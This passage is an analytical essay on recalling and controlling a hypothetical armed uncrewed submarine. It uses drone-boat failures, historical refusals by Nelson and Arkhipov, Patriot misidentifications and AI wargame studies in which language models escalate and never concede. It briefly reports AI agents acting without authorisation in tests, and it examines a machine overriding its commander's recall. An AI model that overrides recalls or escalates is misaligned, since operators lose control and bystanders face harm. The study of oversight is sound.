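Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that drone boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled in May while the navy was trying to launch 30 of them. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at nine in the morning. The boats relied on Lattice, software made by Anduril, which also builds the Ghost Shark. The navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors added unusually critical comments to the follow-up report. OECD's *Anduril's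 AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists a loss of control of uncrewed boats, but it summarises the press coverage and adds no independent evidence.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The navy ended the test early and called in the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol to help with the rescue, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

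Accounts of the cause conflict. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the collision to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". According to a longer account quoted on a blog, Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, the drone's autonomy mode switched itself on while the captain of the towboat was unable to take control. An investigator would look for the fault in the control room if the drone obeyed an order sent by mistake, as in the first account, and in the software if it moved without any order, as in the second.

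Weeks later, one drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, that software failures combined with human error caused both this accident and the one in June. A breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers contributed. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers, which says it stands behind its product.

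An uncrewed submarine may combine a hull, autonomy software and a weapon from three different suppliers, and a recall has to pass correctly from one system to the next. Engineers can test the radio and the security code separately and find that both work, but the submarine may still fail to withdraw.

We cannot estimate from these accidents how often a submarine would fail to obey. None of the reports describes a recall, several details come from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the number of successful tests. Anduril told Reuters that its products' failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that test failures are a natural and intentional part of development. That is partly reasonable, since a navy should prefer to find such faults off California. But support crews there were close enough to see the boats and tow them home, whereas the same fault in a submarine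 might first appear in a foreign strait, where the only people nearby belong to another navy.

### What the boat should do when it hears nothing

The boats in May stopped when something was wrong. This is a common default for machines and often a sensible one, but not in the path of other vessels. An uncrewed submarine also needs a default for loss of contact, and it must first be able to recognise the loss. If the *Petrel* raises its antenna and finds no message, headquarters may have had nothing to send, or someone may have blocked the signal. If the navy sends a short authenticated message at every antenna time, even just to confirm that the mission continues, a missing message will mean that something has failed.

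There are five main options after that.

The boat could **continue** its mission, which suits a seabed survey or a wartime patrol where everyone expected it to be out of contact. But a recall would then have no effect until the boat received it. A coastal state could jam the *Petrel*'s signals on the nineteenth day and then complain that the boat had broken the agreement.

The boat can move to a quiet place chosen before departure and wait there, listening. This keeps both possibilities open for a few days, but waiting uses power, and a hybrid such as the Orca eventually has to surface to run its generators.

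If the boat loses contact, it can return home by a planned route. This protects the agreement between the governments even if the recall never arrives. But it also lets an enemy send the boat home by jamming its communications, without having to break any codes to forge a recall.

The boat can surface and call headquarters by satellite. This is probably the best choice in home waters. Near an unfriendly coast, the other side may capture the boat, along with its torpedoes and cryptographic keys. In a shipping lane at night, its low, dark hull is a collision hazard.

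A boat that shuts down stops its motors and either drifts or, if the water is shallow enough for its hull, settles on the seabed. The 1907 rule on drifting mines is a precedent for switching off a weapon, but it does not require a vessel to stop moving. In peacetime, locking an armed boat's torpedoes and leaving its motors running is nearly always better than a full shutdown.

Martyn (2025) writes in *Robotic Kraken* that existing autonomous navigation systems may temporarily leave their routes when they lose communications, although operators typically still supervise them. He also warns that an intruder who deletes a craft's data can leave it unresponsive, in which case its default behaviour may never run.

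A navy can combine these options. The *Petrel*'s orders could require it to continue through the normal twelve hours, lock its torpedoes after the first missed message, leave for a waiting area outside the strait after 36 hours, and head home after five days. The lock is a simple form of expiring authority. On this timetable, a *Petrel* that kept its antenna down for three days because of the patrol craft would have left for the waiting area after 36 hours, without receiving the recall. In a war, its navy could lengthen every stage so that a day of jamming would not cause its submarines to leave the strait.

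The timetable fails if the software that runs it freezes, as software apparently did in some of the 2025 tests. The lock on the torpedoes should therefore depend on a separate timer that cuts their firing circuit unless a fresh authenticated message resets it. If that timer works, a boat that doesn't return at least cannot fire, which matters a great deal to a navy deciding whether to destroy it.

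## Whether the machine's judgement would be better than the commander's

Even when a recall arrives intact and with a valid code, the *Petrel*'s software may rank staying in the strait above leaving. In the calculation based on the off-switch game, staying was the better choice only if the software's confidence was accurate and the commander was wrong fairly often. Nobody has published direct evidence on either point for uncrewed submarines. The indirect evidence comes from two naval officers who became famous for refusing at the right moment, from automated air defences, and from war games.

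### Nelson and the signal to withdraw

On 2 April 1801 a British fleet attacked the Danish ships and floating batteries moored off Copenhagen. Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson led the attack, while his commander, Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, stayed to the north with the rest of the fleet. Two of Nelson's ships ran aground at once and a third never reached its position. About three hours later Parker could see little through the gun smoke except the grounded ships' distress signals, according to History Today's *Nelson's Victory at Copenhagen*. At about 1.15 pm he signalled the whole fleet to break off. Nelson put his telescope to his blind eye, said that he really did not see the signal, and kept fighting until the Danes accepted a truce that afternoon.

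Nelson's refusal to withdraw may not have been insubordination, although Cavendish, in *The Battle of Copenhagen*, calls it the most famous such act in the Royal Navy's history. Parker's chaplain later said that the two admirals had agreed beforehand that such a signal would give Nelson the option of withdrawing. In Robert Southey's 1813 biography, Parker reasons that Nelson would ignore the signal if he could fight on and could use it as an excuse if he could not.

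However, Parker addressed the signal to every ship, and the captains of the frigates took it as an order. As they turned away, a Danish shot killed their leader, Edward Riou. Colonel William Stewart, who was with Nelson, described Nelson as taken aback and angry, which would be odd if he had been expecting an optional signal. The signal was probably an order, though perhaps one that Parker half hoped Nelson would disobey.

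If the admirals had an agreement, Nelson was in the same position as a *Petrel* under departure orders to continue despite a recall. If they had none, he overrode the order in the strict sense and used the telescope to pretend that the message had never arrived.

Nelson probably judged the fighting better than Parker did, because he knew things that Parker could not see. A retreat would have taken damaged ships through shoals under enemy fire, and several of them ran aground even when they left later under the truce. But the battle may have been unnecessary. Neither admiral knew that conspirators had murdered Tsar Paul of Russia in late March. Paul had been the leading figure in the alliance that the British had come to break up, and his successor soon changed policy. Times Higher Education's *Why Nelson should have deployed his good eye* (2001) cites research by the historian Elizabeth Sparrow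 on an unexplained delay in getting news to the British fleet, and suggests that the battle may have been a tragic error.

### Arkhipov and the torpedo on B-59

The other famous refusal dates from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October one of them, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries while American ships and aircraft were hunting it. In the popular story, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and refused to consent. Thomas Blanton, who directed the National Security Archive in Washington, said in 2002 that Arkhipov had "saved the world", according to Peace News.

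The accounts conflict on nearly every important detail. The dramatic version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio intercept unit. In his recollection, in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now", then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface. In this version the captain changed his own mind. Peace News says he needed the consent of both men to fire, and that he ordered the torpedo ready while the boat was still submerged.

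Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines and was not aboard B-59, gave a different account (National Security Archive, 2022). He placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, American aircraft were flying low over the boat with searchlights and firing their guns. Savitsky took this for an attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and delayed him. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

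Arkhipov was the best witness, but in his only known public account, a talk in Moscow in 1997, he avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo and did not mention his own role. He said that a captain who was blinded and apparently under attack could have ordered a dive by instinct, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it. Savitsky probably came close to using the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him. It is much less certain that Arkhipov formally refused anything.

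The B-59 incident offers some support for trusting a machine. Searchlights do not affect sonar, and software would not rush into a dive for fear of dying. But in Ketov's version, Arkhipov helped by recognising that people who seemed to be attacking were trying to communicate, and software might well be worse at that than a calm officer.

### One refused to stop, the other to fire

Only Nelson stayed after a signal to withdraw, as the *Petrel* would. Arkhipov, on every account, helped to prevent an attack. A boat that followed his example would not fire its torpedoes, and it could still obey the recall. People who cite both men in favour of disobedient machines therefore have one relevant example, Nelson, and he may have had permission to stay.

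Both cases are also famous because they turned out well. Suppose that officers ignore a hundred orders to withdraw and are right in 30 cases. If historians celebrate 20 of the 30 successes and write up only 5 of the 70 failures, officers will have been right in 80% of the cases people remember, but in only 30% of all cases. The real proportions are unknown, since navies have no reason to publicise the officer who stayed too long and lost his ship for nothing. Cases in which an officer obeyed a sensible recall and nothing happened are even less likely to be remembered.

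### Patriot batteries in 2003

Machines that identify targets have a worse record. A Patriot missile battery tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them and can recommend or carry out a launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriots shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot's radar after the pilot's instruments indicated that a radar had locked on to his aircraft.

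The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing on radar, because its flight path fitted criteria that were too broad. The system that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification. The person in charge of the launch had little information beyond what was available to the software.

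These errors were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a small error rate on those aircraft was enough to kill people.

The *Petrel* has the same problem with minelayers. Suppose that 5,000 ships pass through its strait in forty days and one of them is laying mines. If the software recognises a minelayer 95% of the time and mistakes one ordinary ship in a thousand for one, it will raise about five false alarms during the patrol and, most likely, one true one. The chance that any given alarm is right is

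0.95 / (0.95 + 5) ≈ 16%

A survey vessel lowering instruments over its stern might set off a false alarm. If the designers had tuned the software on a test set in which half the ships were minelayers, it would report near certainty that the vessel was laying mines, and it would use that mistaken estimate in deciding whether to obey the recall. Intelligence that somebody planned to mine the strait would make an alarm far more likely to be true, but headquarters would receive that intelligence before the submarine did.

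### War games with autonomous systems

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a war game in which the players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The players set their machines to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate.

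This was one exploratory game, and people decided how its imaginary machines would behave, so it is better evidence of what experts worry about than of what a machine would do. The point about speed hardly applies to a boat that travels at 3 knots and is deciding whether to leave, though it would apply to its torpedoes. The point about signals is more relevant. A patrol craft turning for home may be a sign that the coastal state is keeping to the agreement, but software trained only to track ships might record just a change of course.

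Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Neither saw the other's action until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

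Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use against military forces, featured in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, but a model chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that randomly replaced some actions with more aggressive ones to represent accidents.

The models hardly ever backed down. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

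GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons far more often under a time limit, in all of its games with a deadline and 17% of those without one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A permission to fire that lapses on the thirtieth day is also a deadline, so if the effect is real, a navy would want to know how the *Petrel*'s software behaves just before the permission lapses.

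### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually have lost ground. Real leaders sometimes lose ground by conceding too, but they may also avoid a war, gain an ally or stay in office. The absence of concessions could reflect the scoring as much as the models themselves.

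*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, counts 46 random accidents over the 21 games and makes the narrower objection that Payne's totals include them with the models' own choices. Payne does disclose that accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. The accidents must inflate some of his other figures, but there was only about one for every fourteen choices, and they cannot explain why no model ever conceded.

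League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran similar games and at first got a much calmer result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they gave two fictional nuclear powers a border dispute and let the models write their own moves and set their own aims. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms, the game led to nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, and they cannot tell whether the results differed from Payne's because the models had no set objective or because they had no fixed menu of moves.

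They offer their result as an alternative to the explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which blames the models' training text for containing a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about how crises end peacefully. Both explanations could be partly right. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

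The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. It had no opponent and no score. Just over half the scenarios concerned a crisis, and in those the models chose from five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, though some threatened it in more than 20%. Payne's much higher figure of 95% is not directly comparable, because it is the share of whole games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers.

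Their result on consistency is more worrying for the *Petrel*. They gave each model the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer cannot predict whether a boat will stay if its software would give a different answer on a second try. Part of the variation came from a setting that makes the models' answers partly random, and a navy could turn that setting off. The boat would then give the same answer whenever it received identical data, but the answer could still be wrong, and slightly different sonar data might change it.

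Small changes in wording also affected the models' choices. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

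### From chatbots to submarines

None of these models steers a submarine. Payne told Axios that no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, although armed forces already use such models to advise people. The *Petrel*'s software would more likely combine a sonar classifier with a planning program, neither of which would have been trained on texts about nuclear strategy. The models in the war games also had no superior who ordered them to withdraw. They were playing the leader, so their refusal to concede was not disobedience, and a navy cannot use the percentages to estimate how often a boat would ignore a recall.

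They can suggest what a navy should test. If League and Dawson are right about objectives, an instruction such as "keep the shipping lane free of mines" could make software stay when a looser instruction would let it leave. A simple planning program could fail in the same way. A navy should therefore test the recall repeatedly with the actual mission objective loaded, both near a deadline and far from one.

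However, League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model shares the same biases, so a thousand runs measure its behaviour precisely without showing whether it is right. A fleet of boats with the same software may also all misjudge the same situation on the same night, whereas human commanders will make different mistakes.

To show that a machine judges better than a commander, researchers have to test commanders too. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Those models are now old, and the experts were not submarine commanders, so we can infer little from the result about the best software of late 2026.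 But nobody has published a comparable test in which the software did better at deciding when to ignore an order to withdraw.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that, in tests, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had sometimes done things they were not authorised to do.

### What the boat and the commander each know

On the nineteenth day, the *Petrel* has more information about the strait than anyone ashore. It has hours of sonar recordings of the suspected minelayer, and data on where objects entered the water and how close the patrol craft is. It may also have detected a fault in its own rudder that headquarters doesn't know about. If it has been unable to transmit, the commander has none of this information.

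The commander has information that sonar cannot provide. The commander knows that two governments have agreed to pull back, and perhaps that one of them will abandon the agreement if it finds a foreign boat in the strait tomorrow. The commander may also know that the supposed minelayer is a survey ship, that a minesweeper will arrive before dawn, or that the tanker's owners have already told it to wait.

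The boat is also less able to judge what it is missing than what the commander is missing. Its software can check whether it has reported the minelayer. If it has, and the recall came after the commander had time to read the report, the commander has presumably taken the minelayer into account and the boat has almost nothing to add. If it has not, the software can at least identify what the commander lacks. But it cannot list what the commander knows and it does not. A short recall gives no reasons, so if the order doesn't mention a ceasefire, the boat cannot tell whether there is one.

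A navy could narrow the gap by adding a few bits to the recall giving the reason, such as a political agreement, danger to the boat or a routine change of plan. That would help the software choose how to leave. A boat recalled because of an agreement might leave on the surface with its lights on so that the coastal state could watch it go, while a boat in danger would leave quietly. The added bits would not help much with deciding whether to stay, because they cannot convey how much the agreement matters or what would happen if it failed.

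The boat's local knowledge is most valuable for carrying out the recall. If headquarters orders the boat out by the northern channel and the boat's sonar has just detected mines there, it should go south. The software was right about the channel and the commander was wrong, but the boat still leaves the strait as ordered.

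## Force by a navy against its own submarine

Suppose that two days after the recall, the *Petrel* has not reached the waiting area outside the strait. Its commander does not know whether it missed the order, broke down, or received the order and stayed. The navy owns the boat and nobody is aboard, so the navy is largely free to destroy it outside other states' waters. The difficulties are mostly practical. The navy has to find the boat, confirm its identity, and stop it without doing more damage than the boat would have done.

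### From a repeated message to a torpedo

The navy has five options, and the harsher ones require much more information.

| Step | Where is the boat? | Is it the right boat? | What does it carry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the recall on other channels | Needed roughly, and only for acoustic signals | The code in the message takes care of this | Makes no difference |
| Trigger a built-in shutdown | Needed well enough to avoid stopping it in a ship's path | The code takes care of this | Weapons that the shutdown might leave unlocked |
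| Obstruct or tow it | Needed exactly, and it must surface for a tow | Someone has to see it | Anything that could injure the people handling it |
| Disable it | Needed exactly | Someone has to see it | Weapons, and enough buoyancy to float without power |
| Sink it | Needed exactly | Someone has to see it, or rule out every crewed submarine nearby | Anything that could explode or leak |

The navy should keep repeating the recall while it prepares anything harsher, since repeating it takes little effort. An aircraft could drop a buoy that transmits the order as sound, though the coastal state may hear it too.

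A shutdown command stops the motors, locks the weapons, or both. It can work when the mission software has frozen but the receiver has not. It won't reach a submarine that cannot receive the recall, because it uses the same channels.

Surface ships cannot block a submarine that can pass beneath them, although a net across a narrow channel might. Towing is gentler but can still hurt people. In 2025, a drone boat under tow off California suddenly accelerated and capsized a support boat, so a crew should cut the submarine's power before attaching a line.

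The navy could disable the boat by fouling its propeller with a rope or net, but the boat may then drift into the territorial sea. Sinking it would prevent that but leave two torpedoes on the seabed, where somebody else may recover them.

### What happened when owners opened fire

No navy is publicly known to have sunk its own uncrewed submarine for ignoring a recall. The nearest precedents involve aircraft and one surface drone.

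On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a pilotless target, from Point Mugu in California. It was supposed to fly out over the Pacific, but it stopped responding and turned towards Los Angeles. Two Scorpion interceptors fired 208 unguided rockets at it, and all of them missed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*, the rockets started brush fires, and fragments flew through a woman's home while she and her six-year-old son were inside. The drone then ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, cutting power lines on the way down. The attempt to stop it did far more damage than the drone did, though nobody could have known that while it was heading for a city. It was reasonable to try to shoot the drone down, but not to fire inaccurate rockets over inhabited land.

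The American military did better on 13 September 2009, when controllers lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* confirms that the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, that a crewed aircraft acted to bring it down in a remote area, and that there were no reports of civilian harm. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to engage came only after all options for regaining control failed.

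Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which relays a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the drone was approaching Tajikistan and that an F-15E fighter knocked out its engine with a missile. The controller regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside. If that is right, the link came back too late for days of planning to be useful but in time for a few seconds of steering to help, which is a good reason to keep sending orders until the end.

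The only one of these precedents at sea comes from Romania. On 3 December 2025, navy divers went to inspect an object drifting about 36 nautical miles east of Constanța, well outside the territorial sea. They identified it as a Sea Baby, a type of naval drone that Ukraine uses, obtained approval, and destroyed it with a controlled explosion at about 13:00, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A maritime drone has been neutralized in the Black Sea*. Dumitrescu's *Sea drone detected in Romanian territorial waters not ours, Ukraine says* reports that Ukraine's security service said it had lost no Sea Babies. The drone's ownership is therefore disputed, but nothing suggests that it was Romania's. The case is a precedent for destroying a stray craft that endangers shipping, and the divers could examine this one closely because it was floating.

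Identification can fail even over a country's own capital. On 4 May 2023, Ukraine's air force shot down one of its own Bayraktar TB2 drones after losing control of it over Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Air Force reports destroying Ukrainian Bayraktar drone that lost control over Kyiv* (2023). The explosions lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the president's chief of staff at first said the drone was an enemy's, according to Saudi Gazette's *Ukraine shoots down own drone over central Kyiv* (2023).

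An owner may also fire on its own craft to protect secrets. Russia shot down its own S-70 Okhotnik combat drone on 5 October 2024. *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (Kostina and Kizilov, 2024) reports that British defence intelligence believed the Russians had lost control of it. The BBC inferred in *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* that a Russian jet destroyed it to keep it out of enemy hands, though neither government had commented. A navy might have the same motive for destroying a stranded submarine, but protecting secrets does not justify endangering civilian ships such as ferries.

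### Why not build in a destruct device?

Test ranges use flight termination systems as the standard way to stop runaway aircraft and rockets. Such a system is a separate receiver on board that brings the vehicle down when a safety officer transmits a certain signal. Slides from NASA describe a standard version that is tuned to between 420 and 450 megahertz and responds to three tones in a simple sequence. Another version uses a pattern of eleven characters and is "secure but not encrypted". American guidance on space launches in the Federal Register (2025) treats this receiver as one of two main parts of a flight safety system. The other is tracking equipment that shows the officer where the vehicle is and where it is likely to fall.

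Neither part would work on a submerged boat, because signals at those frequencies barely penetrate seawater and nobody is tracking a boat that is hiding.

A termination system can also destroy a vehicle that is working properly. On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, was flying over California when it picked up a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where another team was testing its own transmitter. According to FlightGlobal, the two ranges did not have to coordinate their frequencies, and the drone flew high enough to receive signals from both. Its receiver could not distinguish one team's signal from the other's. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how the drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral into the desert. The programme later changed its termination method, and the accident helped prompt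 work on a better system for the ranges.

Proper authentication of commands would prevent that mistake, but an explosive charge would bring other dangers. The charge would sit near the torpedoes for months, including in port, where people work on the boat. A fishing crew might haul up the boat in a net with the charge aboard. An enemy who stole the destruct key could also sink the fleet, rather than just send it home as it could with a stolen recall key.

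How to trigger the charge is a harder problem. If the charge needs a signal, it will fail on a submarine that cannot receive its recall order. If it goes off when messages stop arriving, the coastal state can destroy the *Petrel* by jamming its communications, and a broken antenna can also set off the charge.

Valves that flood the hull would remove the need for explosives, but the problem with the trigger would remain. They would also leave the boat and its torpedoes largely intact on the seabed, which is tolerable in deep ocean but unwise in a shallow strait. A destruct device makes most sense during trials, when support vessels follow the boat and keep others away. On a peacetime patrol, the separate timer that locks the torpedoes removes most of the danger with much less risk than a destruct device.

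### The contact may have a crew

A sonar operator can seldom identify an underwater contact directly. The attacker has to infer what it is from its sound, size and movement, and people have died when such inferences were wrong.

On 3 October 1944 a Japanese submarine torpedoed the American escort ship *Shelton* in the western Pacific. The navy asked four American submarines nearby to report their positions. Three did, but the fourth, USS *Seawolf*, which was carrying Army passengers, did not. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf I (SS-197)*, an aircraft bombed a diving submarine even though the area was a safety zone for American submarines. The aircraft marked the spot with dye, and another escort, the *Rowell*, attacked.

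The submarine sent long dashes and dots. The *Rowell* reported that they did not resemble the recognition signals in use, and it continued its attack until debris and a large air bubble came up. The Japanese submarine that had hit the *Shelton* got home safely, and nobody heard from *Seawolf* again. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf (SS 197)* concludes that American forces possibly sank it, but that an accident or an unrecorded Japanese attack could also explain the loss.

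Better sonar has not solved the problem. In February 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine, HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant*, collided while submerged. A British defence ministry spokesman suggested that the boats' protection against sonar may have been too effective, according to Naval Technology. Allies do not always know where each other's submarines are, and the coastal state beside the *Petrel*'s strait is even less likely to disclose where its own are.

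During the Falklands War of 1982, the British considered two ways to avoid hitting their own submarines. Harper's *Submarine Operations During the Falklands War* recounts that Admiral Sandy Woodward wanted his submarines to roam freely but never fire on a submerged contact. Headquarters refused and gave each submarine its own area instead. Neither method helps much with the *Petrel*. A ban on firing at submerged contacts would also prevent an attack on the *Petrel* while it is submerged, and separate areas are unreliable when the navy is looking for a boat that may have left its assigned area.

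Even a rough calculation shows how much identification matters. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a crewed submarine with 50 people aboard is also in the corridor, and that a search is equally likely to find either boat first. One contact in twenty then has a crew. If every attack sinks its target, each attack kills 2.5 people on average. Suppose also that the *Petrel* threatens a ship with 25 people aboard. Attacking the contact saves lives on balance only if the probability that the *Petrel* would otherwise sink that ship is above

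(0.05 × 50) / (0.95 × 25) ≈ 11%

A *Petrel* with locked torpedoes is far from that. The sum also leaves out the war that might follow if the crewed submarine belonged to the coastal state.

### When sinking it is a last resort

A navy should sink its own submarine only if the submarine is a real danger to other people, no milder measure will work in time, a named officer has made the decision, and the attack will not endanger ships nearby or do serious damage on the seabed.

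On the nineteenth day, the *Petrel* may not meet even the first condition. If its timer has locked the torpedoes, it is mainly an embarrassment and a collision hazard. The unfinished withdrawal could become dangerous if the coastal state suspects a trick, but the navy can tell that state it has lost contact with a boat. Hunting for the *Petrel* might make matters worse, because the navy would have to send ships or aircraft back into the strait it has just promised to leave.

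If the lock may have failed, the *Petrel* might mistake an innocent ship for a minelayer and fire on it. Its permission to fire lapses on the thirtieth day, so the navy has to protect shipping for eleven days. It can warn ships by radio and ask both governments to keep survey vessels, and any others that lower equipment over the side, out of the lane. These measures would be inconvenient and would depend on the software applying the expiry date correctly, but they could start within hours.

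Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that an intervention must include detecting the problem, deciding, acting and confirming the effect, all before the harm occurs. Searching for a hidden submarine could easily take too long. On 1 May 1982, the British attacked the Argentine submarine *San Luis* for 20 hours with depth charges and at least one torpedo, and it survived.

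Confirming that an attack succeeded is also difficult. A week later the crew of *San Luis* fired at what they took to be a British submarine, and twelve minutes afterwards they heard an explosion from the right direction. Britain lost no submarines, and Harper suggests that the torpedo may have hit the seabed.

The named officer needs to know about the negotiations and the positions of friendly submarines, and should have rehearsed the decision. Preferably, this officer should not be the one who signed the departure orders, because sinking the *Petrel* could destroy logs that would show those orders were at fault.

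The officer also has to consider what is nearby. A homing torpedo may hit a fishing boat instead of the *Petrel*, and an explosion could break an undersea cable or set off the submarine's own weapons. A wreck in shallow water is a hazard to ships and easier for others to salvage.

The answer changes if the *Petrel* has already torpedoed a survey ship, its lock has plainly failed, and a friendly warship can see it on the surface with a ferry approaching. The warship should try to disable the *Petrel* if there is time and sink it if there is not. If the warship has only a sonar contact, it should have the ferry turn around and hold its own fire.

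### Whether the option makes delegation safer

An officer who believes the navy can always sink a disobedient boat may sign broader departure orders. Suppose recalls fail on 5% of missions and the navy finds its boats in 80% of exercises. If it could find and stop disobedient boats at that same rate, only 1% of missions would end with a boat it could neither recall nor stop.

But the two failures tend to occur together. The *Petrel* missed its recall because it was hiding from a patrol craft, and a boat that hides well from a patrol craft is also hard for its own navy to find. If the navy can find only 10% of boats in that condition, the figure is 4.5%, and the ability to sink the boat removes very little of the risk.

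The search also takes many ships, aircraft and weapons. Argentina had only two operational submarines in 1982, and Britain captured one of them in April. According to Harper, Britain still committed 12 ships, 6 submarines and more than 25 helicopters to countering the threat. The National Interest's *How the Falklands War Could Have Gone Very Differently* adds that the hunt for *San Luis* on 1 May used thirty depth charges and numerous torpedoes and killed several whales. The *Petrel* is probably smaller than *San Luis*, and its navy would search beside an unfriendly coast.

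A navy could make the boat easier to find by fitting a beacon with its own timer. The beacon might start sending coded sound pulses after five days without contact, when the torpedoes would already have been locked for days. The coastal state would also hear the pulses, which is acceptable in peacetime but probably not in war. The pulses would also help a searching ship distinguish the *Petrel* from a crewed submarine, if the ship's sonar operators knew the code.

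## Force by another state against an uncrewed submarine

The coastal state knows much less about the *Petrel* than its owner does. The state's officers have not heard of any recall, and they cannot tell whether a timer has locked the torpedoes. Suppose that on the nineteenth night, a navigation fault lets a current carry the boat 4 nautical miles into the state's territorial sea, and a patrol craft finds it submerged 8 nautical miles offshore. The patrol craft's captain demands that it leave and gets no answer.

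What a captain may do about another state's uncrewed submarine depends mainly on where it is, whether the two states are at war, and whether it seems about to attack. Lawyers have also argued at length about whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. In peacetime the answer matters less than one might expect, but the other rules are hard to follow without it.

### Whether a boat without a crew can be a warship

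Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that contains most of the rules for the oceans, defines a warship. The definition dates from a time when navies had to be distinguished from privateers, private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy trade. The *Petrel* clearly meets only one of the definition's several requirements.

| Article 29 requires | The *Petrel* |
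|---|---|
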